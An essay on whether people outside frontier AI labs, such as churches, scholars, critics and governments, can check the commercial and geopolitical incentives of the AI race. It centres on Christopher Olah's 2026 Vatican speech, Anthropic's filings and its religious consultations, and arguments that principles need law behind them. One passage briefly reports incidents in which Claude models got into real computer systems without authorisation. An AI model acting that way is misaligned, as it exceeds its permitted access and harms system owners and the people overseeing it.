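# Can people outside the AI race offset its incentives? The case for independent oversight

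## What Christopher Olah argued, and what "outside" means

A handful of companies, known as frontier labs, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. In what is called the AI race, these labs compete to build the most capable AI first, as do states, chiefly the United States and China. The race rewards speed, and carelessness could harm people who have no part in it, so people have long argued about who should check what the labs do. Some trust public criticism, others trust binding law, and the companies point to their own arrangements. Sceptics doubt that any check can hold while states are racing.

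Speaking at the Vatican on 25 May 2026, Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that every frontier lab, including his own, works under pressures that can conflict with doing the right thing. He argued that people outside those pressures are therefore needed.

### The speaker and the occasion

Olah leads Anthropic's research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. He did similar work at Google and then at OpenAI. In 2020, he and the group that went on to found Anthropic left OpenAI over safety concerns (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Who is Chris Olah?*, 2026). The same profile puts his wealth at just under $8 billion, so he is exposed to the incentives he described.

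Anthropic was founded in 2021 and makes the Claude models. It is a public benefit corporation, which legally requires it to balance its shareholders' financial interests against both a stated purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

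Olah spoke at the presentation of *Magnifica Humanitas*, the first encyclical of Pope Leo XIV. An encyclical is a letter in which a pope sets out Catholic teaching, and this one is about protecting the human person in the age of AI. The other speakers announced by the Holy See Press Office (2026) were two cardinals and two theologians, so Olah was the only one from the AI industry. Leo also spoke, although popes usually leave such presentations to officials and invited experts (Colsy, *Vatican to present Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical on May 25*, 2026).

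The New York Times reported on 29 September 2026 that the pope's firm position against AI consciousness had alarmed Olah so much that he proposed pulling Anthropic out of the event. Catholic Culture's *Anthropic cofounder made case to Vatican that AI could be conscious* quotes this passage and the newspaper's statement that he and his team privately lobbied the pope's advisers once they reached the Vatican. The Catholic Herald's *Anthropic co-founder nearly pulled out of Magnifica Humanitas launch* (2026), which also relies on the Times, reports that he went ahead because he felt a responsibility to voice his concerns. The encyclical denies that AI systems have experiences or feel joy or pain. Olah told the audience that his team finds internal states that "functionally mirror" joy and fear, and that he does not know what this means. Leo had signed the text ten days before the event, so the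 episode is poor evidence on whether a lab could get a church to change its teaching. But it does show that a lab tried to persuade one of the outside voices its co-founder was about to praise in public.

### Why the frontier costs so much

The first pressures Olah lists are commercial, and Anthropic's accounts give an idea of their size. A lab needs computing capacity to train each new model and then to run it for customers. It has to reserve much of that capacity before it knows how much the next model will earn.

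Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, found seven infrastructure contracts in the filing, worth a total of $630 billion. About 70% of that, or $441 billion, is non-cancellable, so Anthropic owes it whether or not it uses the capacity. These fixed commitments equal more than nine years of sales at the pace of the second quarter of 2026, when revenue was $11.6 billion. The comparison overstates the burden, because revenue in the first half of the year was roughly fourteen times that of a year earlier, but it shows how heavily the company is counting on further growth.

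Anthropic is in no danger of running out of money soon. It held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, and its sales in the second quarter were about double its computing costs, which they had not covered at the end of 2025. But it has promised to buy more capacity in the years ahead, and to pay for it, the company needs customers to keep preferring its models, which they will do only if the models keep up with rivals'. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and xAI in June but warned that the lead could be fleeting, since Google was raising $80 billion for its own expansion. Anthropic also sells through some of its rivals. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that nearly half of its revenue passes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

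Commercial survival is therefore hard to separate from work at the research frontier. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who examined the filing closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), thinks the core of the business plan is AI that helps build better AI. On his reading, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

### The argument

Anthropic published the speech as *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"* (2026), and the Vatican published a slightly different version with the same reasoning, *Address by Christopher Olah* (2026).

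Olah begins with the pressures that act on every frontier lab, and he makes no exception for Anthropic. Labs must stay commercially viable and at the research frontier. They also face geopolitical pressure, which he does not explain further, and what he calls the "older, plainer pressures of pride and ambition".

Olah's argument rests mainly on his next claim, that many people in the labs sincerely intend to do the right thing, yet "we will always be influenced by those incentives". Suppose a team must decide whether to hold back a new model for another month of tests. Its members know that a rival will release first if they wait, and they believe their own lab is the more careful of the two. Each of them can honestly conclude that the tests already done are enough, and the incentive will still have shaped the decision. Good character offers little protection because the incentives bias people's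 judgment of what is right.

Olah concludes from this that it is "enormously important" to have people outside the incentives who pay close attention and are willing to say hard things. In Anthropic's copy of the speech, these people also "insist on safety", but the Vatican's copy lacks the phrase. He probably said it, because Angelus News (2026) quoted it in a report of the event, though the reporter could have taken it from Anthropic's website. "Insist" is the strongest verb he applies to outsiders in the speech, and a lab can still ignore them.

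The outsiders Olah names are religious communities, civil society, scholars and governments, and Anthropic's copy adds "all people of good will". He asks them to take AI seriously, look closely and "push events in a better direction". He wants informed critics who will say when a lab is failing, and people of moral standing whom the pressures cannot sway.

Olah's second argument for outsiders is that the questions AI raises are bigger than the AI research community. What character a model should have, for instance, is a matter for philosophy, religion and society at large. One participant in Anthropic's earlier meetings with religious thinkers told Scientific American that he remembered staff saying the questions had become "too big for us". If the problem is that a lab lacks knowledge, outsiders can help by giving advice, which the lab can welcome without giving anything up. The argument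 from incentives is harder for a lab to accept, because people whose judgment is distorted need someone who can contradict them, even if that may hurt the business.

Olah most wants to hear from the Church on three subjects: the duty to the global poor if AI displaces labour on a large scale, the meaning of human flourishing in a world full of AI, and the nature of the models themselves. These subjects belong almost entirely to the argument from knowledge, and none is about whether a particular lab is testing its models properly or releasing them too soon.

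### What the speech leaves open

Olah does not propose a law, a body to examine labs, or a power to delay or stop them. He mentions governments once, in a list. His remark that "we do not have a mechanism" is about sharing the gains of AI among nations, and he makes no similar remark about checking the labs. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Chris Olah says AI cannot be steered by AI labs alone* fairly judged that he offered a framing but no policies.

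Some coverage overstated the speech. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that in Olah's view outside critics "must supervise the industry", and Catholic Times (2026) ran its report under a headline about "global moral oversight". Neither copy of the speech contains the word "supervise" or "oversight". Leo came closer to the idea in his address, published by the Vatican in *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), where he compared AI with nuclear technology and said that great technical power needs "public control" as well as moral discernment. He went further in his encyclical, calling for strong laws and independent oversight, as The Decoder reported.

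The omission is understandable in a short speech at a religious ceremony, and Anthropic has supported national standards for transparency and testing elsewhere. It still matters because, if sincerity cannot free a lab from its incentives, it is unclear why criticism would. Critics who can only persuade depend on the lab's willingness to act on what they say, and by Olah's own account that willingness is under pressure too.

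Criticism can change a lab's incentives if it drives away customers or staff. Nolan reports that Anthropic concedes in its filing that employees may leave if they come to feel it is not living up to its values. Olah could defend his request this way, but he does not. Without this argument, critics could say he is handing others a responsibility that belongs to the labs.

### Voice, access and authority

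An outsider may have any of three things, and much of the dispute comes from treating them as one.

A public voice is the ability to judge a lab openly and be heard. An outside critic, as the term is used here, has a public voice but no power to compel. Access is what an outsider may see: the lab's models, internal records, training data and staff. Authority is the legal power to make a lab disclose, change, delay or stop something. Independent oversight is the examination of a lab by a body that the lab does not control and that has access to nonpublic evidence. That body may or may not have authority.

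In practice, an outsider can have one of these without the other. The Church has one of the largest public voices in the world but almost no access, and Leo himself said that it does not possess technical answers. Some of the religious scholars Anthropic has consulted since the autumn of 2025 are in the reverse position. Many of them signed nondisclosure agreements, according to Hale (2026), in *NYT*, a commentary on the Times report. They learned things the public did not, but gave up some of their freedom to talk about them.

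Anthropic's share offering is a small example of authority. Under American securities law, the company could not sell its shares until its registration with the Securities and Exchange Commission took effect. The public knows about the $630 billion in contracts because the law required the company to disclose them in order to sell shares. But this authority covers only the sale of shares, so it does not let the commission decide when a model is safe to release. The cover of the filing also states that no regulator has passed judgment on the document's accuracy.

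Access often depends on a lab's goodwill. On the page that carries Olah's remarks, Anthropic also announces that it plans to work with METR, an organisation that tests AI models, on an independent review of incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems without authorisation. That commitment is voluntary, and no law enforces it. Letting outsiders look is also a much smaller sacrifice for a lab than slowing down. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will take in embedded evaluators on its own, but will adopt the other measures it calls "Pacing the Frontier" only if the whole industry does.

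The main positions differ over which of these is enough. Those who rely on critics think a voice can influence a lab, because labs need the good opinion of customers, recruits and legislators. Advocates of law answer that a lab can wait out anyone who lacks authority. People who favour the companies' own arrangements think access by invitation, together with a well-designed board, can provide much of the oversight needed. Sceptics doubt that even authority is enough, because the states that hold it are in the race themselves.

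### Who is outside what

Olah lists several pressures, and a person can be free of one but strongly affected by another. He still speaks of people "outside those incentives" as if there were one boundary.

Churches are far from the commercial pressure and have no research frontier to defend. But the Catholic Church has closer ties to the industry than the scene in the Synod Hall suggested. The National Catholic Reporter (2026) describes a decade of private meetings between the Vatican and technology companies, and an ethics pledge that Microsoft, IBM and Cisco signed but Anthropic did not. Bishop Paul Tighe, a senior Vatican official, contributed to the drafting of Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out the values it wants the model to have. His advice may have improved the constitution, but if the Vatican ever judges it, the Vatican will partly be judging its own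 official's work.

Most scholars have no stake in a lab's sales, but those who study its systems need access to them, and the lab can decide whom to invite back. Pride and ambition also affect people in universities. Brian Patrick Green, who directs technology ethics at Santa Clara University, also contributed to Claude's constitution, and he later joined thirteen other Catholic scholars in a court brief that called Anthropic a "responsible and moral corporate citizen". He has also said that the company is by no means perfect and that it has not ruled out autonomous weapons altogether. His case shows that one person can be a lab's adviser, supporter and critic, which makes it hard for a reader to know how much weight to give his praise.

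Even a charity that sells no AI is only as free of the AI race as its donors are. If it holds donated shares in an AI lab, it grows richer as the lab's value rises, so it too is under commercial pressure.

External auditors, which a lab or regulator hires to check safety practices against a standard, can have the access that critics lack, and they do not compete to build models. But an auditor that the lab chooses and pays has a commercial interest in being hired again, and a severe report may make that less likely. Whether an auditor counts as outside depends more on who appoints, pays and can dismiss it than on its own character.

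Governments are the only outsiders with the authority to stop a lab. They can pass laws without any lab's permission, and they do not depend on any one company's sales. But they also face the most geopolitical pressure to let labs continue, because they are the competitors in that part of the race. The Trump administration backed a ten-year ban on state-level AI regulation, arguing that the United States had to remain competitive. A government can also be a lab's customer. Anthropic lost a $200 million Pentagon contract after opposing certain military and surveillance uses of its models.

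## The case for outside critics

Critics cannot stop a lab as governments can, but they can object to a model on the day a lab announces it, in any country, without waiting for a parliament to vote. They can also change a lab's incentives by persuading the people it depends on but does not control. Customers can switch to a rival, researchers can leave for one, and legislators can decide that the industry needs tighter rules.

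### Four ways criticism can work

Critics can notice what people inside a lab have reasons to overlook. Olah had this in mind when he spoke of "those who can see what we, from inside, cannot". In an essay from the Cosmos Institute, which runs fellowships for technologists, one critic argues that Anthropic has a detailed account of how to form Claude's character but no comparable account of how Claude shapes its users. Someone who takes every half-finished thought to a chatbot gets good answers but loses practice at working them out. The critic asked Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, whether Claude leaves its users better able to think without it, and Clark said the company had not measured that. Because Anthropic earns its money when people use Claude, it has little commercial reason to hurry to find out.

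Any attentive user could have raised that question. But if a lab cuts a safety test short or finds a flaw in an unreleased model, nobody outside can notice without access. The critic also has to understand the technology well enough to be right, and someone with influence in the lab has to listen.

Criticism can also make bad conduct expensive for a company. There is at least some sign that good conduct can be profitable. A caption in The Washington Post's *Can a chatbot have a soul?* (2026) notes that Anthropic's downloads and paid subscriptions surged after it refused to let its AI be used for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Employees can also react to what they see. *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted by The Salt Lake Tribune, mentions an Anthropic researcher who resigned and warned that AI's own builders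 thought it might wipe out humanity before the end of the decade.

This works only if customers and staff find out what a lab has done and have a better alternative. If every frontier lab does the same thing, a customer gains nothing by switching, and a researcher who resigns may leave the work to someone less worried. So the pressure works better on practices that differ between labs, such as military contracts, than on those they share, such as the pace of the race.

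A third effect happens inside the lab, where staff often disagree and a critic can give one side an argument to use. Charles Camosy (2026), in *Silicon Valley has more pro-human allies than you think*, holds that many people at the labs share the Catholic Church's pro-human vision. Suppose one of them wants another month of tests. Her colleagues may put this down to temperament if she argues alone, but if she can point to a published objection that customers and reporters have read, she is warning them of a risk to the company. She has to be senior enough to attend the meeting and secure enough to speak. The objection also has to be specific, because a general call to slow down will not help her much in an argument about one test.

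Finally, critics can put a question on the political agenda. The pope's demand to "disarm" AI led the coverage of his encyclical worldwide, according to Hale. Mowshowitz, in *RTMH*, finds central errors in the encyclical but is still glad it exists, because he thinks market incentives and strategic pressures cannot be left to steer the technology alone. Attention still has to turn into votes, and Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* faults technical experts for sounding the alarm before they had built a coalition with broad appeal. Hedged demands, such as asking chief executives to commit to a pause if everyone else pauses too, can rally only a limited number of people. Churches have the large memberships that the experts lack. But critics who succeed in this way do so by getting someone with authority to act, which supports the case for law at least as much as the case for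 relying on criticism.

### Why churches and scholars

People who want religious bodies in this role say that they think long-term, don't depend on AI revenue and have standing with the public. Joanna Shields, a former Google and Facebook executive who went into British politics, made part of this case in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (2026). "Regulation can't keep up with this," she said, adding that religious leaders have billions of followers and long experience of "shepherding people's moral safety".

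Churches' long time horizon is an advantage on some questions. A church has no model to release next quarter, so it can take the time to ask what chatbots will do to a generation of children. Churches have also taken up AI without being asked. In 2023, the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, passed a resolution that called on its members to help shape AI before it changed their communities. But a lab may decide within weeks whether a test result should delay a release, and a body that speaks through resolutions and encyclicals will usually respond too late to influence that decision.

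Churches have the stronger claim to financial independence because they do not rely on selling AI for income. Scholars' independence is harder to judge because some universities take money from technology companies. Even a person with no financial stake in a lab can enjoy being its guest. Hale writes that many of the theologians Anthropic has entertained are working class by Silicon Valley standards, and that luxury hotels and tasting menus "can be intoxicating".

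Public standing is the most doubtful of the three advantages, because religions disagree. Rabbi Diana Gerson of the New York Board of Rabbis told the Associated Press that religious communities "see priorities differently". Some scholars think the labs misunderstand the religions they are consulting. The anthropologist Webb Keane, quoted in *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (Fauria, 2026), objects to treating religion as a rule book from which a company can extract principles. That approach favours the scriptural faiths and distorts traditions that do not see themselves mainly as systems of ethics. Paolo Carozza, a legal scholar who sits on Meta's Oversight Board, fears that an AI system "just throws it all together" and so fails to make sense of any tradition. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said that ChatGPT should reflect something like a "weighted average"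 of humanity's moral view.

When advisers disagree, the lab can also choose whichever advice is easiest to follow. Moral standing also doesn't confer technical expertise. People may trust a bishop on grief or dying, but he has no special knowledge of whether a lab has properly tested if its AI could help someone make biological weapons. Religious critics can say what a lab owes to other people, but they need help from critics who can read the test results to find out whether the lab is meeting those obligations.

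### The consultations of 2026

Anthropic has done more of this than any other lab, at least in public. The Cosmos Institute counts more than a dozen gatherings. In late March 2026, about 15 Catholic and Protestant leaders from churches, universities and business spent two days at the company's San Francisco headquarters. A meeting in late April included Jewish, Hindu, Mormon, Sikh and Greek Orthodox participants, according to Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*.

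Many participants signed nondisclosure agreements covering Anthropic's unpublished research, and the company required that key parts of many conversations stay confidential. One April dinner was at an expensive restaurant, and participants went home with a coffee mug and a bound copy of Claude's constitution. David Decosimo, a theologian at the University of North Carolina, complained that Anthropic had courted religious leaders under nondisclosure agreements "all while wining & dining them to the max".

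Anthropic asked them mostly about Claude. The March group discussed how Claude should answer people who are grieving or at risk of harming themselves, what attitude it should take to its own shutdown, and whether it could be called a "child of God". Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, told Fauria that staff first explained their models in lay terms and then listened to the visitors' responses. She found the discussions "pretty nerdy", in a good way, and more rigorous than the ones she'd had with other technology companies. The Catholic Herald reports that Olah was interested in whether an imitation of the sacrament of confession might affect a model's understanding of itself.

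Brian Patrick Green, the Santa Clara ethicist, said a few of the Christian guests had wondered at first whether Anthropic was looking for political allies. All four participants who spoke to The Washington Post came away believing that it sincerely wanted outside views. "Do they have blind spots? Yes," Green said. "That's exactly why they want us there."

They were less sure what would happen to their advice. Green told Scientific American that people at his meeting listened with great interest but wondered how to use what they had heard. Another participant wrote for AI and Faith, an organisation that advises technology companies, about a suggestion that Anthropic train Claude to integrate two conflicting perspectives, and wondered how anyone could do that.

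Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) reports one concrete result. Scholars of neuroscience and character formation had told Anthropic staff how a mentor can serve as an external conscience for someone under pressure to act against their own values. Researchers then gave Claude a tool it could call during a task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude tended to call it just before consequential actions. When the researchers built the tool into Claude's decision loop, rates of misaligned behaviour fell markedly on several internal evaluations. They do not yet know how much of the effect comes from the reminder and how much from the pause.

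The company also influenced its guests. According to the Times report, one purpose of the meetings was to raise the possibility that AI could be conscious. Of the 20 thinkers its reporter interviewed, many had arrived sceptical that models might have feelings, many left ready to take the question seriously, and at least a few left convinced. Green said that sentience was not central to the March meetings, so the emphasis probably varied. Still, the guests' changes of mind are at least as well documented as any change in the company.

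Other labs have done less, or said less about it. Representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic joined religious leaders in New York in the spring for the first "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable, organised by the Geneva-based Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities. Shields, a partner in the project, hopes it will produce norms that companies will abide by, though these would be voluntary. Meta, Google and Amazon have sent people to meet with the Vatican, and Fauria describes Microsoft's religious outreach as vigorous.

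### Whether a guest can still be a critic

Guests don't gain a share in a lab's profits by accepting its invitation, so in that sense they remain outside the commercial pressure. But the host chooses the guests and the subject. Green was invited through a friend of a friend, after Anthropic had asked for names. Such a list will lean towards people the company's acquaintances respect, even if nobody intends it. Green had also taken Anthropic's side in court, though nothing suggests that this earned him his place. He and Camosy signed the Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists' *Brief of Amici Curiae in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which supported the company and was dated 16 March, shortly before the summit.

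Many people under nondisclosure agreements still talked to reporters, and some were openly uneasy, but the agreements do cover unpublished research. A guest who saw a result suggesting that a model was dangerous could not reveal it, even though this is the evidence the public would most need.

The Vatican managed the relationship differently. Leo had settled his text before the launch, which the Vatican hosted. Cardinal Michael Czerny first invited Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who declined, and Olah came in his place. Leo could speak with the lab as an outsider because he had chosen his own subject and did not need its permission to publish. It is uncertain whether that distance will last. Guzik (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Christopher Olah urges global moral oversight of AI at Vatican presentation* that Leo told Olah he accepted Olah's invitation "to walk together".

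### Oliver Meier's objection

Oliver Meier thinks Olah's whole request is an evasion. His commentary *Want to prevent nuclear war caused by AI?*, published by the European Leadership Network on 8 June 2026, begins with Robert Oppenheimer and other scientists who built the first atomic bomb and then used their prestige in Washington to argue for controls on it. They failed, but some were willing to suffer serious consequences for trying. Meier says the Vatican gave Olah a similar opportunity to accept the industry's responsibility and to set out how it would reduce the risks. Instead, Olah blamed "incentives" for what companies choose to do and left it to others to insist on something better.

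Meier contrasts Olah's speech with Leo's encyclical. Leo calls private companies the main drivers of AI development and says that people who design or finance products that thrive on human weakness "bear a moral responsibility". Olah said that what AI means for children's minds and people's work were "not questions a lab can answer", and asked the Church to keep working on them. Leo describes a new colonialism that extracts health and genetic data from vulnerable regions. Olah said that no mechanism exists for sharing AI's gains with the world, and that the Church has historically refused to let the world ignore such problems. Meier calls this a shrug and says it leaves the Church to deal with the damage the companies do.

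Meier finds Olah's silence about war the most telling part. Leo had warned that autonomous weapons make war more feasible and less subject to human control. Olah could have cited Anthropic's own refusal to give way to the Pentagon, but did not. Meier speculates that this was because Anthropic had still supported the American war against Iran, or because it wanted the Pentagon's business back. He concludes that nobody can count on the companies for help, so governments and international organisations must impose the rules.

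Some of this criticism is unfair. Olah had seven minutes, as Meier concedes, and his line about what a lab cannot answer followed a question about what a flourishing life with AI would look like, which no company should settle alone. But he also included parents' worries among the things a lab cannot answer, and a lab can answer some of those because it decides how its chatbot behaves with children.

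The best reply to the main charge is that admitting a bias does not excuse it. A judge who owns shares in a company that comes before her court should say so and hand the case to a colleague, not promise to try hard to be fair. Olah similarly argues that sincerity cannot remove the bias, so someone else has to look. An executive who believed himself immune would have less reason to accept a check. Shlomit Wagman (2026) reads the admission this way and asks what Silicon Valley and the Holy See know "that governments do not". She also cites Amodei, who has named AI companies themselves as "the next tier of risk" and said that leaders like him should not be the ones to decide the technology's future. Read this way, Olah's admission supports Meier's own conclusion.

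But the judge gives up the case, whereas Olah's speech named no decision that Anthropic would let anyone else make, and the company remains free to ignore the critics he asked for. The reply also treats the incentives as something that happened to the lab, when Anthropic's founders chose to compete at the frontier and the company signed the computing contracts that now make it dependent on growth. Someone who knows that a commitment will bias him has a reason to hesitate before making it. The reply also leaves out what a lab should do while it waits for a binding check. Until one exists, only the people who run the lab can hold back a model, so they still have the responsibility that Meier wants them to accept.

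### Ethics washing

Meier accuses Olah of handing responsibility to others. Other critics suspect that the consultations themselves are ethics washing, which means talking about ethics to look responsible or ward off regulation without changing conduct. Such talk can still benefit a company, because customers and recruits think better of the company and legislators may conclude that the industry is already dealing with the problem.

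Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, said of the labs' turn to religion that "at best it's a distraction" and at worst it diverts attention from things that matter. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, objects that talk of making AI ethical assumes companies will build it, when people should first ask whether they want it at all. Brian Boyd, who works with religious groups for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, sees "some aspect of PR", but also a moral obligation that the companies are recognising late and, in some of their people, earnest questioning.

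Green rejects the charge in Anthropic's case. The effort seems sincere to him, and he points out that religious thinkers would quickly spot a fake and the company would struggle to recover from the backlash. Carissa Véliz, an ethicist at the University of Oxford, doubts it is worth trying to work out whether executives are sincere. She would rather judge what they do, taking into account the incentives in their business model. Olah's own argument supports her, because if sincere people still bend to their incentives, a sincere consultation can lead to the same conduct as a cynical one.

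The better test is therefore what a company does before and after it consults outsiders. In a consultation that matters, the company asks while the decision is still open, includes questions whose answers could cost it money, and lets the people it consults publish their disagreements. Afterwards it reports which advice it took and which it rejected, and why, so that outsiders can compare the advice with its conduct.

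By this standard Anthropic's record is mixed. The reminder tool is a real result that anyone can trace from a conversation to an experiment. But a tool that makes Claude behave better also makes it a better product, so it doesn't show how the company treats advice that would hurt its business. Anthropic's published account mentions no advice that it turned down. The company says later conversations will cover work, institutions and the distribution of power, and outsiders may well give it unwelcome advice on those subjects. The suspicion that Anthropic wants to ward off regulation fits less well, since allies of President Trump accuse it of supporting too much regulation. That suspicion better fits the Faith-AI Covenant, whose backer says that law cannot keep up and offers norms that nobody would enforce.

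## The case that ethical principles need law behind them

Leo XIV, whose encyclical Olah had come to Rome to praise, does not think criticism is enough. *Magnifica Humanitas* discusses governing AI in paragraphs 95 and 105 to 110, where Leo argues that ethics "in the abstract" is insufficient and that principles need law and independent oversight behind them. The Next Web's *Pope Leo's first encyclical reads as tech regulation as much as theology* quotes his list of remedies: "robust legal frameworks", independent oversight, well-informed users, and politicians who accept their responsibility. Outside critics can inform users, but most of the list is work for governments.

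Leo also argues that making AI more moral is insufficient if a few people decide its morality. This goes further than Olah's worry about incentives. Even if Anthropic's staff were immune to commercial pressure and gave Claude a character that most people would admire, a small group in San Francisco would still have decided how a system with millions of users talks about death, sex and politics, and nobody outside could make them change it. A legislature at least answers to voters, although Californian voters have no obvious right to decide for people in Kenya either.

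The encyclical's other demand is to free AI from "armed" competition, which includes the AI race itself as well as autonomous weapons. If any lab that slows down loses the race, an appeal to conscience mainly affects conscientious labs, which then fall behind the others.

Leo XIV (2026), in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, a speech to AI researchers on 30 October, warned that people who see AI merely as a race to win may look only at the finishing line and forget those left behind. He said a reliable system that serves people is more valuable than a hugely powerful one whose consequences nobody can properly foresee or control. He thought the most urgent problem might be that we already know many of the right principles but lack institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice. Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge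 facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026) quotes his demand for "shared standards, independent oversight and clear mechanisms of accountability", so that people can examine and challenge decisions about AI and obtain a remedy for harm.

The Pope had a friendly audience. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, organised the meeting with the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics body. The guests named in Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* include the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark, who have both argued for regulation for years.

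### What followed from the Rome Call

The same academy had already tried principles without institutions to enforce them when it launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics in February 2020. Microsoft and IBM signed the pledge at the start, and Cisco joined in 2024. The signatories committed to transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. The pledge included no inspector, no penalty, and no test that outsiders could use to tell whether a signatory was keeping it.

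Jewish and Muslim leaders signed the Rome Call in 2023, and representatives of Asian religions followed at Hiroshima in 2024. Its effect on products is much harder to find. The most promising case came within four months of the first signatures, when IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition software and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police. But both companies acted during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, and IBM explained its decision to Congress in terms of racial justice and policing. The pledge may have made the decision easier for people inside the companies, but the protests explain the timing better.

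Microsoft also said it would hold back until the United States had a national law on facial recognition, and the Rome Call encouraged new regulation for such technologies. So even the pledge's supporters did not expect it to be enough without regulation.

### Why principles work better in medicine

The year before the Rome Call, Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute explained in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019) why such pledges were likely to disappoint. He counted at least 84 initiatives that had published ethical principles for AI, many of them close to the four classic principles of medical ethics. Medicine is the most encouraging precedent because its principles do shape what doctors do, so he asked what medicine has that AI development lacks. He found four things: a common aim backed by duties to the patient, a long professional history, tested methods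 for turning principles into practice, and ways of holding people to account.

Doctors share the aim of making the patient well, and they have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. AI companies owe their main duties to shareholders, and what suits a developer may not suit users or the other people a system affects. Anthropic's balancing duty as a public benefit corporation narrows this difference a little, but it is weaker than a duty to put someone first. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce it. A user can sue over an injury under ordinary law, but not because the directors gave her interests too little weight. Basis Point Insight's opinion piece *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* calls AI companies' use of this corporate form "a wildly successful form of ethics-washing", though it describes the form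 itself as promising. The gap between medicine and AI development may be wider than Mittelstadt suggests, because a dangerous model could kill people who never used it, and even a strict duty to customers would not cover them.

Medicine's norms also have a long history, and many of them were responses to terrible failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on human beings, and American rules for research in the 1970s followed the Tuskegee study, in which doctors left Black men's syphilis untreated. Mittelstadt thought AI developers came from too many backgrounds to have a comparable culture. Frontier labs are an easier case than the whole field he was describing, because there are few of them and researchers move from one to another. Most also publish a safety framework, which is a lab's own rules on which dangers it tests for and what it does when it finds them. In *Senate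 Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, the California Legislature accepted that the major developers had made such frameworks an industry practice, but added that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient".

The labs have made the most progress on turning principles into practice. Hospitals do this with ethics committees, licensing boards and precedents. Labs now test models for particular dangers before release, and Anthropic trains Claude on a written constitution and measures whether Claude follows it. But Mittelstadt's deeper objection still applies. People can sincerely read words like "fairness" and "dignity" in conflicting ways, so every step from a principle to a working rule involves a new moral choice, which agreement on the principle does not justify. At a lab, the company makes that choice, which is what Leo objects to. The work also costs money,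 and Mittelstadt expects companies to drop it when it conflicts with commercial aims.

Law bears most directly on accountability. A doctor who breaks the rules can lose her licence and with it her living, whereas someone expelled from a professional body in computing can go on working as before. Individual AI researchers are still in that position, but since the start of 2026 California has been able to fine the companies that employ them.

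Mittelstadt concedes that negligence has occurred in medicine and that hospitals also face financial pressure. He would count ethical principles a success if they led to a legal framework with clear duties to users. He recommends licensing the developers of high-risk systems, opening companies to independent ethical audits, and judging businesses as well as individual engineers. He also discloses that DeepMind, now Google's AI lab, had reimbursed him for conference travel, a small example of how hard it is to find a critic with no ties to AI companies.

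### An experiment on a code of ethics

Researchers can test the claim that a code of ethics changes little by itself. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short dilemmas on topics such as collecting users' data, reporting problems and being honest with customers. Most of the dilemmas came from questions programmers had posted online, and the rest came from an earlier study of business ethics.

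Each participant imagined starting work as lead developer at a fictional company. The researchers told a randomly chosen control group, 34 students and 56 professionals, that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the other 29 students and 49 professionals that the backbone was the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society. They showed this second group a short version of the code and let them open the full one. For each dilemma, participants chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

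The code made no statistically significant difference to responses to any of the 11 dilemmas, among either students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company's cars ran software that detected an official test and cut pollution only during the test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code said they would write the test-evading software, as did 21 of the 56 in the control group. It is sobering that around two in five experienced developers said they would cheat a regulator, whether or not they had seen the code.

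The experiment's groups were so small that the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect. They recorded what people said they would do, and a real manager and deadline might have changed the answers in either direction. The control group had also just read that the company valued strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a general appeal to ethics rather than with no mention of ethics. Some dilemmas were too easy to show much. For example, only one of the 63 students said they would take confidential data home on a personal drive.

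Other research is more favourable to codes. McNamara and his co-authors cite six earlier studies in other fields that found fewer unethical decisions where there was a code, and two that found no effect. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) that helps to reconcile these findings. It found that a code's mere existence has no discernible effect on unethical conduct, but that a code does have an effect when an organisation builds it into its culture and actively enforces it. Nobody in the ACM experiment faced a penalty, so it is better evidence of how little a code does on its own than of how well sanctions work.

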